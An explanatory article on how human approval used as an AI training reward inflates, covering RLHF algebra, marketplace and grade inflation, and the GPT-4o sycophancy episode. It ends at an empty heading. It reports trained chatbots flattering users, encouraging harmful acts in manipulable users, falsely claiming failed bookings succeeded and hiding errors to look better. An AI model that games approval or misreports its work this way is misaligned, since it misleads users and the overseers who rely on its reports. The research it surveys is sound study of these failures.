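# Inflation of human approval when approval is used as an AI's reward

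## How human approval becomes a reward, and what it means for it to inflate

Approval inflation is a rise in the approval that people give an AI's answers without a matching rise in the quality of those answers. Approval here means any favourable judgment from a person: a click on a thumbs-up button, a score on a scale, or the choice of one answer over another. Similar inflation is older and better known in school grades and in star ratings on online marketplaces. With AI, developers also turn the judgments into a reward, the number that training pushes an AI to increase, so a change in what approval stands for can change how the AI behaves.

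The usual method for turning human approval into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human judgments and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of a new answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use a reward model in this last step because human raters could not score answers fast enough.

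### From a judgment to a reward

The simplest kind of approval data is a click. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. The team labelled an answer 1 if a user had given it a heart and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so they assembled a million examples in which 10% had one. They then trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the answer.

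With scores, developers fit a regression: the reward model reads an answer and tries to output the number that the rater gave. With choices between two answers, the reward model assigns a number r to each, and training penalises it by

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1 (statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model). Only the difference between the two numbers enters the penalty. Add 10 to both and nothing changes. Neither route seems to have much of an edge in accuracy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best regression model reached 92.7 and the best choice-based model 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. But a regression model absorbs the general generosity of its raters, while a choice-based model never sees it.

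The reinforcement-learning step is the same whichever judgment the reward is based on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it for ChatGPT: developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses according to the reward signals, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Developers usually combine several rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then trained three versions of the chatbot with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Developers also commonly penalize drifting too far from the starting model. The algorithm updates the model to increase predicted approval, and no part of the process measures quality directly.

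This is worrying because of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, though they note that others include emotional validation, avoiding pushback and praising work more than it deserves. The wider sense suits this subject better, since praise can raise a score without any false statement.

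### Four parts of a score

It helps to write a score as a sum:

score = quality + leniency + influence + noise

A rating is the sum of quality, leniency, influence and noise, but the rater reports only the total. Quality is how good the answer is by the standard the rater should be applying. Leniency is how generously the rater is marking at the time, and it can drift. Influence is how much the answer raises the rating by means other than its quality, such as flattery, a confident framing or a warm farewell. Noise is the rest, and it averages out over many ratings. Approval inflates when leniency or influence goes up and quality does not.

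The line between quality and influence is blurry. When Han and colleagues trained their chatbot to collect hearts, its tone became more positive and bubbly, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Someone who came for company may well count a warm tone as part of a good answer. The formula cannot determine whether that warmth is quality or influence, so someone has to decide what the answers are for.

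The word "inflation" is often used for three different effects. Shared inflation raises the scores of all answers by the same amount, as when every rater becomes more generous. Selective inflation raises some scores more than others, as when raters give higher scores to answers that contain flattery. The ceiling effect occurs because the scale has a maximum, and once many answers reach it, their scores no longer differ.

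For example, two answers to the same question might have true quality 3.0 and 3.4 on a five-point scale. These figures are averages over many raters, which removes the noise in individual ratings.

| Case | Weaker answer | Better answer | Better minus weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Every rater 1 point more lenient | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Every rater 2 points more lenient | 5.0 | 5.0 (5.4 is off the scale) | 0 |
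| Flattery worth 0.6 in the weaker answer only | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.2 |

Raising both ratings by one point of leniency doesn't change the gap between them, but raising them by two removes it, even though neither answer has been favoured. With real raters, the gap starts to shrink earlier because anyone who would already have given a 5 can't give a higher rating. Flattery is the smallest of the three changes, but it is the only one that puts the answers in the wrong order.

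The Meta experiment shows selective inflation of this kind. Users tended to leave hearts as a closing note, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of answers from the version with no weight on hearts, 2.0% at a weight of 0.1 and 2.8% at 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the versions weighted at 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version with no weight, but their average helpfulness was 4% and 16% lower. The most heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

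The fall in helpfulness is only a reward model's estimate, and part of it probably reflects training effort that went to hearts instead of helpfulness. The goodbyes are harder to dismiss. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots in commercial use, thumbs-up clicks have the same defect because users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. That team decided against optimising predicted clicks directly and instead used them as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

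Shapira and colleagues looked for selective inflation inside reward models. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. A shift shared by all responses to a prompt can't produce that result, because it would raise both averages equally. On the remaining questions the corrections scored higher, so the fault affects a large minority of cases and is not a general preference for agreement. The responses were generated under instructions to agree or to correct, so the experiment measures which responses reward models favour and is weaker evidence of how often a chatbot would agree with a mistaken user without such instructions.

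### Why a constant leaves the update unchanged

Shared inflation sounds as if it should ruin training. Mostly it does not, and the reason is a short piece of algebra.

Let π(y) be the probability that the language model gives answer y to some prompt, and R(y) the reward for that answer. Write ∇ log π(y) for the direction in which to move the model's internal settings so that y becomes more probable. A policy-gradient algorithm, the standard kind in RLHF, moves the settings along the average

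E[ R(y) ∇ log π(y) ],

where E is the average over the answers the model writes. Now add a constant c to every reward. The update gains the extra term c · E[ ∇ log π(y) ], and this term is zero:

E[ ∇ log π(y) ] = Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities add up to 1, so no adjustment can make every answer more probable at once. Adding the same bonus to every answer's reward therefore doesn't change the update. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, express the update as the covariance between the reward and ∇ log π(y), which stays the same when the reward shifts by a constant.

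That argument concerns the average update. Training uses a limited sample of answers, and there a baseline does the work. In a common arrangement the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each. If every reward rises by c, so does the mean, and

(R + c) − (mean + c) = R − mean.

The constant cancels out of each single update, as the two answers from the table show. Without inflation their mean is 3.2, so training pushes the weaker answer down by 0.2 and the better one up by 0.2. With one extra point of leniency the mean is 4.2 and the pushes are the same. At the ceiling both answers equal the mean, so both pushes are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. With flattery the mean is 3.5, and training pushes the weaker answer up by 0.1 and the better one down by 0.1.

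A baseline that stays fixed while the rewards climb still gives the right update on average, but Han and Hu show that the update's variance grows without limit as the baseline falls further behind, so training becomes noisier. They also point out an exception, which arises because a slightly different copy of the model has often written the answers. The algorithm corrects for this by reweighting the answers, and developers cap or clip the weights to keep them from exploding. A constant added to every reward can then change the average update, unless the algorithm subtracts the group mean or centres the terms in some equivalent way.

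Some algorithms make the ceiling effect worse. One popular variant, group relative policy optimization, divides each reward's difference from the group's average by the spread of rewards in the group. Lambert notes that this gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards barely vary. Near the ceiling, the remaining variation may be mostly noise, which the division magnifies.

The algebra also assumes that the inflation is the same for all the answers in a comparison. Suppose raters scored an older model's answers in January and a newer model's in June, and became a point more generous in between. A reward model fitted to both batches can learn to reward the newer style of answer because it comes with higher scores. The pooled data then contain selective inflation, even though the raters favoured neither model. Differences between kinds of conversation can cause a similar problem. *CharacterFlywheel*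 reports that the ratio of positive to negative clicks differs a good deal between, for instance, romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict clicks by recognising the type of conversation. A baseline for each prompt would cancel that difference in the update, but it would not help if the reward model had learned to recognise role-play and little about which of two answers is better.

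So the damage to training comes from lost differences and from selective inflation. A uniform rise in generosity does little harm there by itself.

### What shared inflation still spoils

Outside the training loop, people read scores as absolute numbers, so a constant added to every score matters. Suppose last year's model averaged 3.4 and this year's would average 3.0 by the same standard, but raters have become one point more lenient. This year's model then averages 4.0, and the developer records a gain of 0.6 even though the model got worse by 0.4.

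Fixed pass marks fail in the same way. A developer who keeps only answers scoring at least 4 for further training would have rejected both answers in the table before the raters became more lenient, and would accept both afterwards. A rule that no model ships below a certain average score has the same problem. Han and colleagues recommend predicted hearts as one such check before release. Their reward model predicted changes in the live heart rate with a correlation of 0.95 over ten versions of the chatbot. Leniency cannot change the scores of a frozen reward model, but the scores of a new one trained on clicks from more generous users would have a different zero point.

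An A/B test keeps leniency from distorting the comparison between two versions. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version during the same weeks, so leniency affects approval of both equally. Flattery still distorts the comparison because it raises approval of only the version that flatters. Users in such a test liked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew days after release for sycophancy.

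Accounts of approval inflation differ on its cause and remedy. One view is that raters cause it by growing lenient, because giving low marks has drawbacks for them that giving high marks does not. Another is that the trained system causes it, because training strengthens whatever raises approval, and flattery raises approval more easily than better work does. A third view is that better measurement can correct the inflation, through firmer scales, comparisons instead of scores, or judgments collected where the AI cannot influence them.

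## The view that approval rises because low marks are costly to give

Approval can inflate without anyone trying to inflate it. If giving a low mark causes trouble for raters and giving a high mark doesn't, they will lean towards high marks and become more lenient while quality and influence stay the same. The best evidence for this view comes from online marketplaces, which keep years of ratings.

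In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose in all five marketplaces they studied. Their main case is a large site where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. The others are a competing labour site, a home-sharing site, a rental site for a durable good and a site for local services.

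On the main site, the average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, according to an earlier working paper (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019). About half a star of that rise came in 2007 alone. The share of contracts with a perfect 5 went from 33% to 85%. Nearly 30% of contracts got fewer than three stars at first, and almost none did by the end.

The site already guarded against retaliatory ratings. When a contract ended, each side had 14 days to rate the other, and neither saw the rating it had received until both had submitted one or the time ran out. A freelancer therefore couldn't respond to a bad rating by giving one, so ordinary tit-for-tat does not explain the rise.

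### Better work or lower standards

Ratings can also go up because people are happier with what they bought. The site might have become better at matching employers with freelancers, or the weakest freelancers might have left. To tell this apart from falling standards, Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of the same employers' satisfaction, one that would be less exposed to leniency. Roughly,

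fall in standards = actual rise in ratings − rise predicted from the second measure.

If the second measure has also inflated, the subtraction removes too much, so the result is only a lower bound.

Their first such measure is a private rating. From April 2013 the site asked employers, "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?" It told them that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see the reply. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less during the same period. Of the employers who would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Employers almost never gave a good private answer and a bad public rating.

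In June 2014 the site replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the following months the average private score fell while the average public rating rose slightly, for the same employers and the same contracts. It is hard to see how better work could produce both changes. Some employers might have become stricter in private while the work improved, but the 2019 paper reports checks against this explanation. I expect a sceptic would find the private scores the hardest part of the evidence to explain.

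The second measure is the written comment that employers leave with their star rating. Comments are less useful than stars for comparing freelancers, and a freelancer can complain more easily about a missing star than about a lukewarm tone. The researchers trained a model to predict the star rating from the comment, using only comments from a short early period, so its predictions reflected how many stars went with a given degree of enthusiasm at that time. The predicted ratings for later comments also rose, but much less than the actual ratings.

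Estimates of how much of the rise is due to lower standards changed as the work developed. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) attributed at least 35–45% of the rise over six years to lower standards. The 2019 paper raised the estimate to more than 50%. The abstract of the published 2022 article attributes "much of the observed increase" to inflation and gives no percentage. Lower standards therefore account for a large part of the rise and greater satisfaction for some of the rest, but the exact split depends on the method.

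In a later draft, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) used a simpler check that needs no predictive model, comparing the stars that accompanied identical phrases in different years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The comparison assumes that "terrible" described equally bad work in both years. It would exaggerate the fall in standards if employers had begun to use the word for milder disappointments, and understate the fall if they had grown reluctant to use it and kept it for the worst cases.

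None of these methods separates a rater's own leniency from the influence of the person being rated, since a freelancer who begs for five stars also raises the public rating without raising satisfaction. In a survey by the site, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. The marketplace is therefore good evidence that raters lower their standards, but weaker evidence that they do so entirely unprompted.

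### How a rising average makes a low mark harsher

Reluctance to give low marks explains why ratings are high, but Filippas and colleagues need a second step to explain why the ratings keep rising.

Employers use ratings to decide whom to hire, so a freelancer who gets a low rating loses future work. The freelancer may then complain, speak badly of the employer who gave it or refuse further jobs, and the employer may feel bad about the harm. To avoid this, an employer who privately thinks the work deserved a 3 gives a 4, and enough such decisions raise the average.

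The higher average then changes what a 4 means. On the main site, a 4 was above average at the start of 2007 and far below average in 2016. Future employers who compare freelancers will treat the later 4 as a warning, so it now hurts a freelancer as much as a lower mark used to. Employers become as reluctant to give a 4 as they once were to give a 3, and the average rises again.

The formal model is simpler than this story, because it has only two ratings, good and bad. Some freelancers are strong and do a job well with probability q_H; the rest are weak and do it well with probability q_L. The next employer sees the latest rating and pays what it predicts the freelancer's work will be worth. Let D be the difference in pay between a freelancer with a good rating and one with a bad rating. An employer who has received bad work gains b from telling the truth, but bears a fraction c of the freelancer's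 loss. That employer gives a false good rating when

b ≤ c · D.

The size of D depends on what everyone else does. If θ is the share of strong freelancers, k the share of jobs that go badly, and p the share of employers who report bad work truthfully, then Bayes' rule gives

D = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / [k(1 − pk)].

Suppose that half the freelancers are strong, that strong ones succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, and that a successful job is worth 1. Half of all jobs then fail, whatever the ratings.

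| Employers who report bad work truthfully | Share of ratings that are good | Pay after a good rating | Pay after a bad rating | Difference, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Half | 75% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Almost none | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The share of good ratings doubles although the freelancers' work doesn't improve. By the last row, a good rating has no predictive value, because an employer would pay 0.50 for a freelancer with a good rating and the same for one chosen at random. Bad ratings have become rare, but they are still as informative as before.

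The last column shows that the penalty for a bad rating shrinks as more employers inflate, because a good rating is then worth less. This contradicts the verbal account. Take an employer with b = 0.10 and c = 0.4. If everyone else is truthful, the loss from honesty is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144, which exceeds b, so this employer inflates. If almost everyone else inflates, the loss is 0.072, which is less than b, so it tells the truth. Inflation in this model can therefore stop partway. The upward ratchet requires a scale whose middle marks can come to seem low, and raters who know roughly what the current average is.

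The claim about where the process ends also became weaker between drafts. In 2019, Filippas and colleagues described a stable outcome in which everyone gives good feedback regardless of performance. In 2020, they wrote only that employers are more likely to do so. They added in both drafts that the degree of inflation depends on how much the rated party can harm the rater. The example above fits the 2020 wording better.

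### What happened when private ratings became public

After collecting private scores for ten months, the site began showing employers each freelancer's average private score. It released the scores in batches so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score, unless everyone in a batch had given the highest possible score or everyone had given the lowest.

This change helps separate two reasons employers might give generous scores. If they inflate scores only because they fear reprisals, hiding their identity should protect them and the scores should stay the same. If they dislike harming a freelancer's prospects, the scores should rise, because a low score now does harm. Filippas and colleagues found that private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. They conclude that employers were reluctant to harm freelancers' prospects.

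The first effect was small, with the gap between the actual private scores and those predicted from the comments widening by roughly 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. The 2019 paper projected that, at the observed rate, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years. This projection assumes that the rate seen over a short period stays constant, so it would not hold if the rise slowed as the average approached a stable level.

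Another possible explanation for the rise is that freelancers asked for high scores. They had a reason to ask once the private scores counted, and anonymity did not stop them from asking before the employer filled in the form. Some employers may also have doubted that the scores would stay anonymous. The change is therefore good evidence that scores rise once they have consequences for the person rated, but weaker evidence that guilt is the reason. Filippas and colleagues see a tension between giving ratings consequences and keeping them informative.

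### Grades given to students and grades given back

In schools, the pressure to give high grades can come from other graders. In October 2025 Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education reported that A's made up more than 60% of grades in the college, compared with about a quarter two decades earlier. Some of that increase may reflect better work, but the marketplace method can't be used to determine how much because there is no second, private grade to compare.

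Harvard's grading committee describes the rise in grades as a collective-action problem, a situation in which each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off. An instructor who grades more strictly than her colleagues puts her students at a disadvantage, and students can avoid her course. Even if she believes grades are too high everywhere, she may still have good reason not to lower hers first. Grades can rise this way even when instructors feel no guilt about giving low marks and don't fear the students they grade. This account also explains why the faculty voted in 2026 on a cap on A grades, which would bind all instructors at once, rather than on an appeal for restraint.

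Wellesley College had set a limit much earlier, in 2004, when it began expecting average grades in most introductory and intermediate courses to be no higher than a B+. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared departments that had to lower their grades with those already under the limit, such as economics and the sciences. Grades, enrolments and the number of majors fell in the affected departments, and students gave the professors lower ratings.

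The last result concerns the ratings students give professors, which professors can raise by grading generously. If lower grades reduce a professor's ratings while the teaching stays much the same, part of the earlier approval was a reward for lenient grading. The comparison is imperfect because fewer students enrolled, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. It is still better evidence than a correlation between high grades and high ratings, which could arise because good teachers produce good students.

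A chatbot that comments on a user's essay or business plan is in the professor's position, because it is marking the work of someone who may then rate it. Generous comments could raise the chatbot's rating, just as generous grades seem to raise a professor's. In the score formula, this extra approval is influence because it comes from something the rated party does. The Wellesley evidence therefore supports the view that raters are generous for reasons other than quality, but it suggests that part of the cause lies with the party they are rating.

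### What a low mark costs someone who rates an AI

A chatbot has no income to lose and can't speak badly of a user to other chatbots, so the main deterrent to low marks in the marketplace model is almost absent. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where the rated party can do little to harm the rater, and they suggest this is why ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out. By that reasoning, ratings of AI answers should resemble product reviews more than ratings of freelancers or drivers.

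Smaller deterrents to low marks remain, and the most obvious is effort. If a thumbs-down opens a form asking what went wrong and a thumbs-up does not, the low mark takes longer, and many dissatisfied users will give no rating. Filippas and colleagues found a similar pattern in the marketplace data, where employers with a bad private opinion were far more likely to leave no public feedback.

Average approval can be too high even when every rating is sincere, because dissatisfied users may be less likely to rate. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 40 are not. If 10% of the satisfied users click and only 5% of the dissatisfied ones do, the developer receives six thumbs-up and two thumbs-down, or 75% approval. The Meta team that trained a chatbot on heart emojis avoided this error by counting every answer without a heart as 0, but that method treats satisfied users who never click the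 same as annoyed ones.

Paid raters face different pressures. A company might require a written reason only for low scores, so a strict rater would spend more time per answer. Or it might compare each rater's scores with those of colleagues, so a strict rater would look out of line, like the strict instructor at Harvard. These effects follow from the incentives, but neither the marketplace nor the grading evidence tests them. A company could also create the opposite pressure by checking for overly generous scores.

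The remaining deterrent to giving low marks is social. People soften their opinions when the person they are judging asks for them, and *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether they do the same for a machine. Thirty participants worked with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance, some on that same computer, some on an identical computer elsewhere, and some on paper. Those who answered on the computer they were judging rated it more favourably, and their answers varied less. A second experiment, with voice-based computers, had the same result.

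The sample was small, with thirty people divided among three conditions, and computers were much less familiar then than they are today. In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), Heyselaar repeated an early experiment on the theory that people treat computers as social actors (CASA). Her participants did not treat desktop computers as if they were human, and she suggests that the effect may hold only for emerging technology. If so, people might be more polite to chatbots than to desktop computers, since chatbots are newer and converse in a human way, but neither experiment measured how people rate a modern chatbot.

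Even if users are polite to chatbots, one cause of the steady rise in marketplace ratings would still be missing. A user who rates a chatbot's answer usually cannot see how other people rated other answers, and has no reason to know that 4 has become a bad score. Politeness would make ratings generous, but not increasingly so. Constant generosity has little effect on training, as long as it applies equally to all the answers being compared and leaves room at the top of the scale.

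It is doubtful that this effect applies equally to all answers. In the 1999 experiments, the favourable ratings depended on which machine asked the question. A chatbot that ends an answer by asking whether it helped could therefore get a politer rating than one that leaves the question to a separate form.

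## The view that training teaches the AI to inflate its own approval

If people rate some answers higher than their quality deserves, training on those ratings will tend to make such answers more common. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

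The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, the results of its usual pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy either. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and decided to release the update.

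By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer, more tentative account of 2 May said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the new reward likely added to the shift, because clicks can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

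Neither post reports retraining the model without the click reward, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that reward. The A/B tests were not an independent check, because they relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the new reward.

### How much a rewarded habit grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, who found that reward models favoured agreement with a user's mistake on 30–40% of questions, also worked out how such a preference changes behaviour. They assume that training maximises

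average reward − β · (distance from the original model),

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A small β lets the model move a long way in pursuit of reward. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number, so in their paper a large β means strong pressure.)

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The probabilities that maximise the expression above are

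π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight w = exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

Now let g be 1 for an answer that flatters and 0 for one that does not, so that the average of g is the share of flattering answers. Write E₀ for an average over the original model's answers. Z is then the average weight, E₀[w], and the share of flattery after training is E₀[g·w] / E₀[w]. Subtracting the original share gives

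change in share = (E₀[g·w] − E₀[g]·E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(g, w) / E₀[w].

Cov₀ is the covariance under the original model. It is positive if the answers that flatter tend to have higher weights than those that don't. This result is exact. If r/β is small, w is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

change in share ≈ Cov₀(g, r) / β.

To first order, then, a habit grows in proportion to its covariance with the reward. Equal leniency towards all answers doesn't covary with any habit, so it has no effect on that growth, just as it had none on the policy-gradient update.

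For a habit that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p)d, where p is the original share of answers with the habit and d is the extra reward they receive on average. Suppose that 30% of the original model's answers flatter, and that these receive 0.2 more reward on average. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives a predicted change of 0.42, so the share would rise from 30% to 72%.

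The original odds of a flattering answer are 3 to 7. If every flattering answer earns the same extra 0.2 in reward, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.2/0.1) = e² ≈ 7.39. The new odds are about 3.17 to 1, so 76% of answers are flattering.

| β | Share of flattery, first-order formula | Share of flattery, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 114% (impossible) | 96% |

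The approximation assumes that 0.2/β is small. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 2, so the two answers are close partly by luck. At lower values of β, the approximation is no longer reliable.

The first-order formula can also get the direction wrong when rewards vary a lot among the flattering answers. Suppose β is 0.1 and every plain answer has a reward of 0. Nine in ten flattering answers score −0.1, but one in ten is very persuasive and scores 0.4. The exact share of flattering answers then rises from 30% to 71%, because the exponential weight greatly magnifies the few high scores. The first-order formula instead predicts a fall to about 20%, because flattering answers score 0.05 less than plain ones on average, and a developer who compares only average rewards would also miss the rise.

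If the original model never flatters, the original share p is 0 and there is nothing to amplify. The formula assumes that the original model already produces every answer under consideration with some probability, but real training can produce new behaviour as the model changes.

The same arithmetic illustrates OpenAI's explanation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the main reward takes 0.1 off a flattering answer and the click reward adds 0.3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery loses 0.02 overall, and at β = 0.1 the share of flattering answers falls from 30% to 26%. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, flattery gains 0.02, and the share rises from 30% to 34%. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training even when each reward stays the same.

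Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They separated the questions on which the reward model scored agreeing with the user's mistake above correcting it from those on which it scored correction higher. As N increased, agreement became more common on the first group and less common on the second. Optimisation can therefore make a model more truthful when the reward favours the truth. They also found that a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

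Even in this account, the reward originates with human raters. A reward model can learn to prefer agreement only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, so any such preference reflects how people judged those pairs. Raters may slightly prefer agreement, and training then enlarges that preference.

### Training on users who reward the wrong things

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even for the time and had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and gave the feedback.

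| Conversation | What raised the simulated user's approval | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire | Encouraged drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claimed success, or steered the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making it | Left out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead |
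| Politics | Agreement | Agreed with even extreme views |

In each round the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the team trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down label for each answer, not two answers to the same prompt. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

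In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is reasonable for the booking case, because nobody could see that the booking tool had failed, but it is a strange assumption about people who come for therapy. The researchers therefore reduced the share of manipulable users in the therapy conversations, eventually to 2%. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds suggested independence. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the manipulable users' backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

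Training can teach the model to give bad advice to the 2% of users who like it, even though the other 98% dislike it. This is because the reweighting by exp(r/β) happens separately for each prompt, and here the prompt includes what the user has revealed about themselves. As long as some cue separates the two groups, the model can gain approval from one without losing any from the other. If approval among the 2% rose from 20% to 90%, average approval across all users would rise by only 1.4 percentage points.

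The team tried two main remedies. They first mixed conventional safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests had already been poor at detecting the problem. The model trained with 2% manipulable users scored the same on them as it had before training.

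The other remedy was to have a second AI, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations it considered harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The filter had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

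The obvious weakness is that Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist and the model can identify them, but not how many real users are like this. The researchers argue from the 2% result that a small minority would be enough. They got similar behaviour from Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these are much weaker than current chatbots.

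They also expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can benefit only from weaknesses that are common among raters. That protection disappears if raters write the prompts, because the prompts can reveal something about who they are.

### Approval for work the rater cannot see

Even a user who isn't gullible can approve of a failed booking, because the chatbot seems to have done something that it hasn't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of failure precisely. In its model, a person sees only part of what an AI does, forms a belief about the rest, and gives feedback according to how good all of it seems.

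Let G be the true value of what the AI did, by the person's own standard, and G_obs the value it appears to have. The overestimation error is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G).

A policy, meaning the way a trained AI chooses its actions, shows **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy if two conditions hold:

1. Its average overestimation error is higher than that of the reference policy.
2. Its average apparent value is also higher.

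Both conditions are needed because an AI could meet the second by doing better work, and could meet the first by misleading people while looking worse overall. Together they describe an AI that looks better than the reference and that people overrate more.

Lang and colleagues use the example of an AI that installs software for a user and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −6 if the error is hidden, because the user then doesn't know what to fix. Skipping the installation is worth 0. A user who finds no message can't tell whether the AI skipped the step or hid a failure. If they think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, they would value the empty log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Hiding the error raises the apparent value from −5 to −1.2 but lowers the true value from −5 to −6. The overestimation error rises from 0 to 4.8, so both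 conditions hold.

A sufficiently suspicious user would remove the AI's incentive to hide errors. A user who saw a 90% chance of a hidden failure would value the empty log at −5.4, which is worse than an honest error message. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example and found that the AI stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

Suspicion can also lead to what the paper calls overjustification, in which the AI does worse work to keep people from underrating it. An AI might fill the log with details that the user doesn't want, because a silent success would look like a skipped step. The main theorem compares a policy that looks best but isn't with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof assumes unlimited feedback, that the same events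 always produce the same observations, and that people choose more or less rationally given what they believe. The authors consider the last assumption optimistic.

The definition compares averages and does not refer to intentions, so an AI can meet both conditions without representing the user's beliefs at all. It also does not cover every kind of approval inflation. For example, a person may give a higher score because they enjoyed a compliment, without having any false belief about the work.

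### Habits that travel with quality

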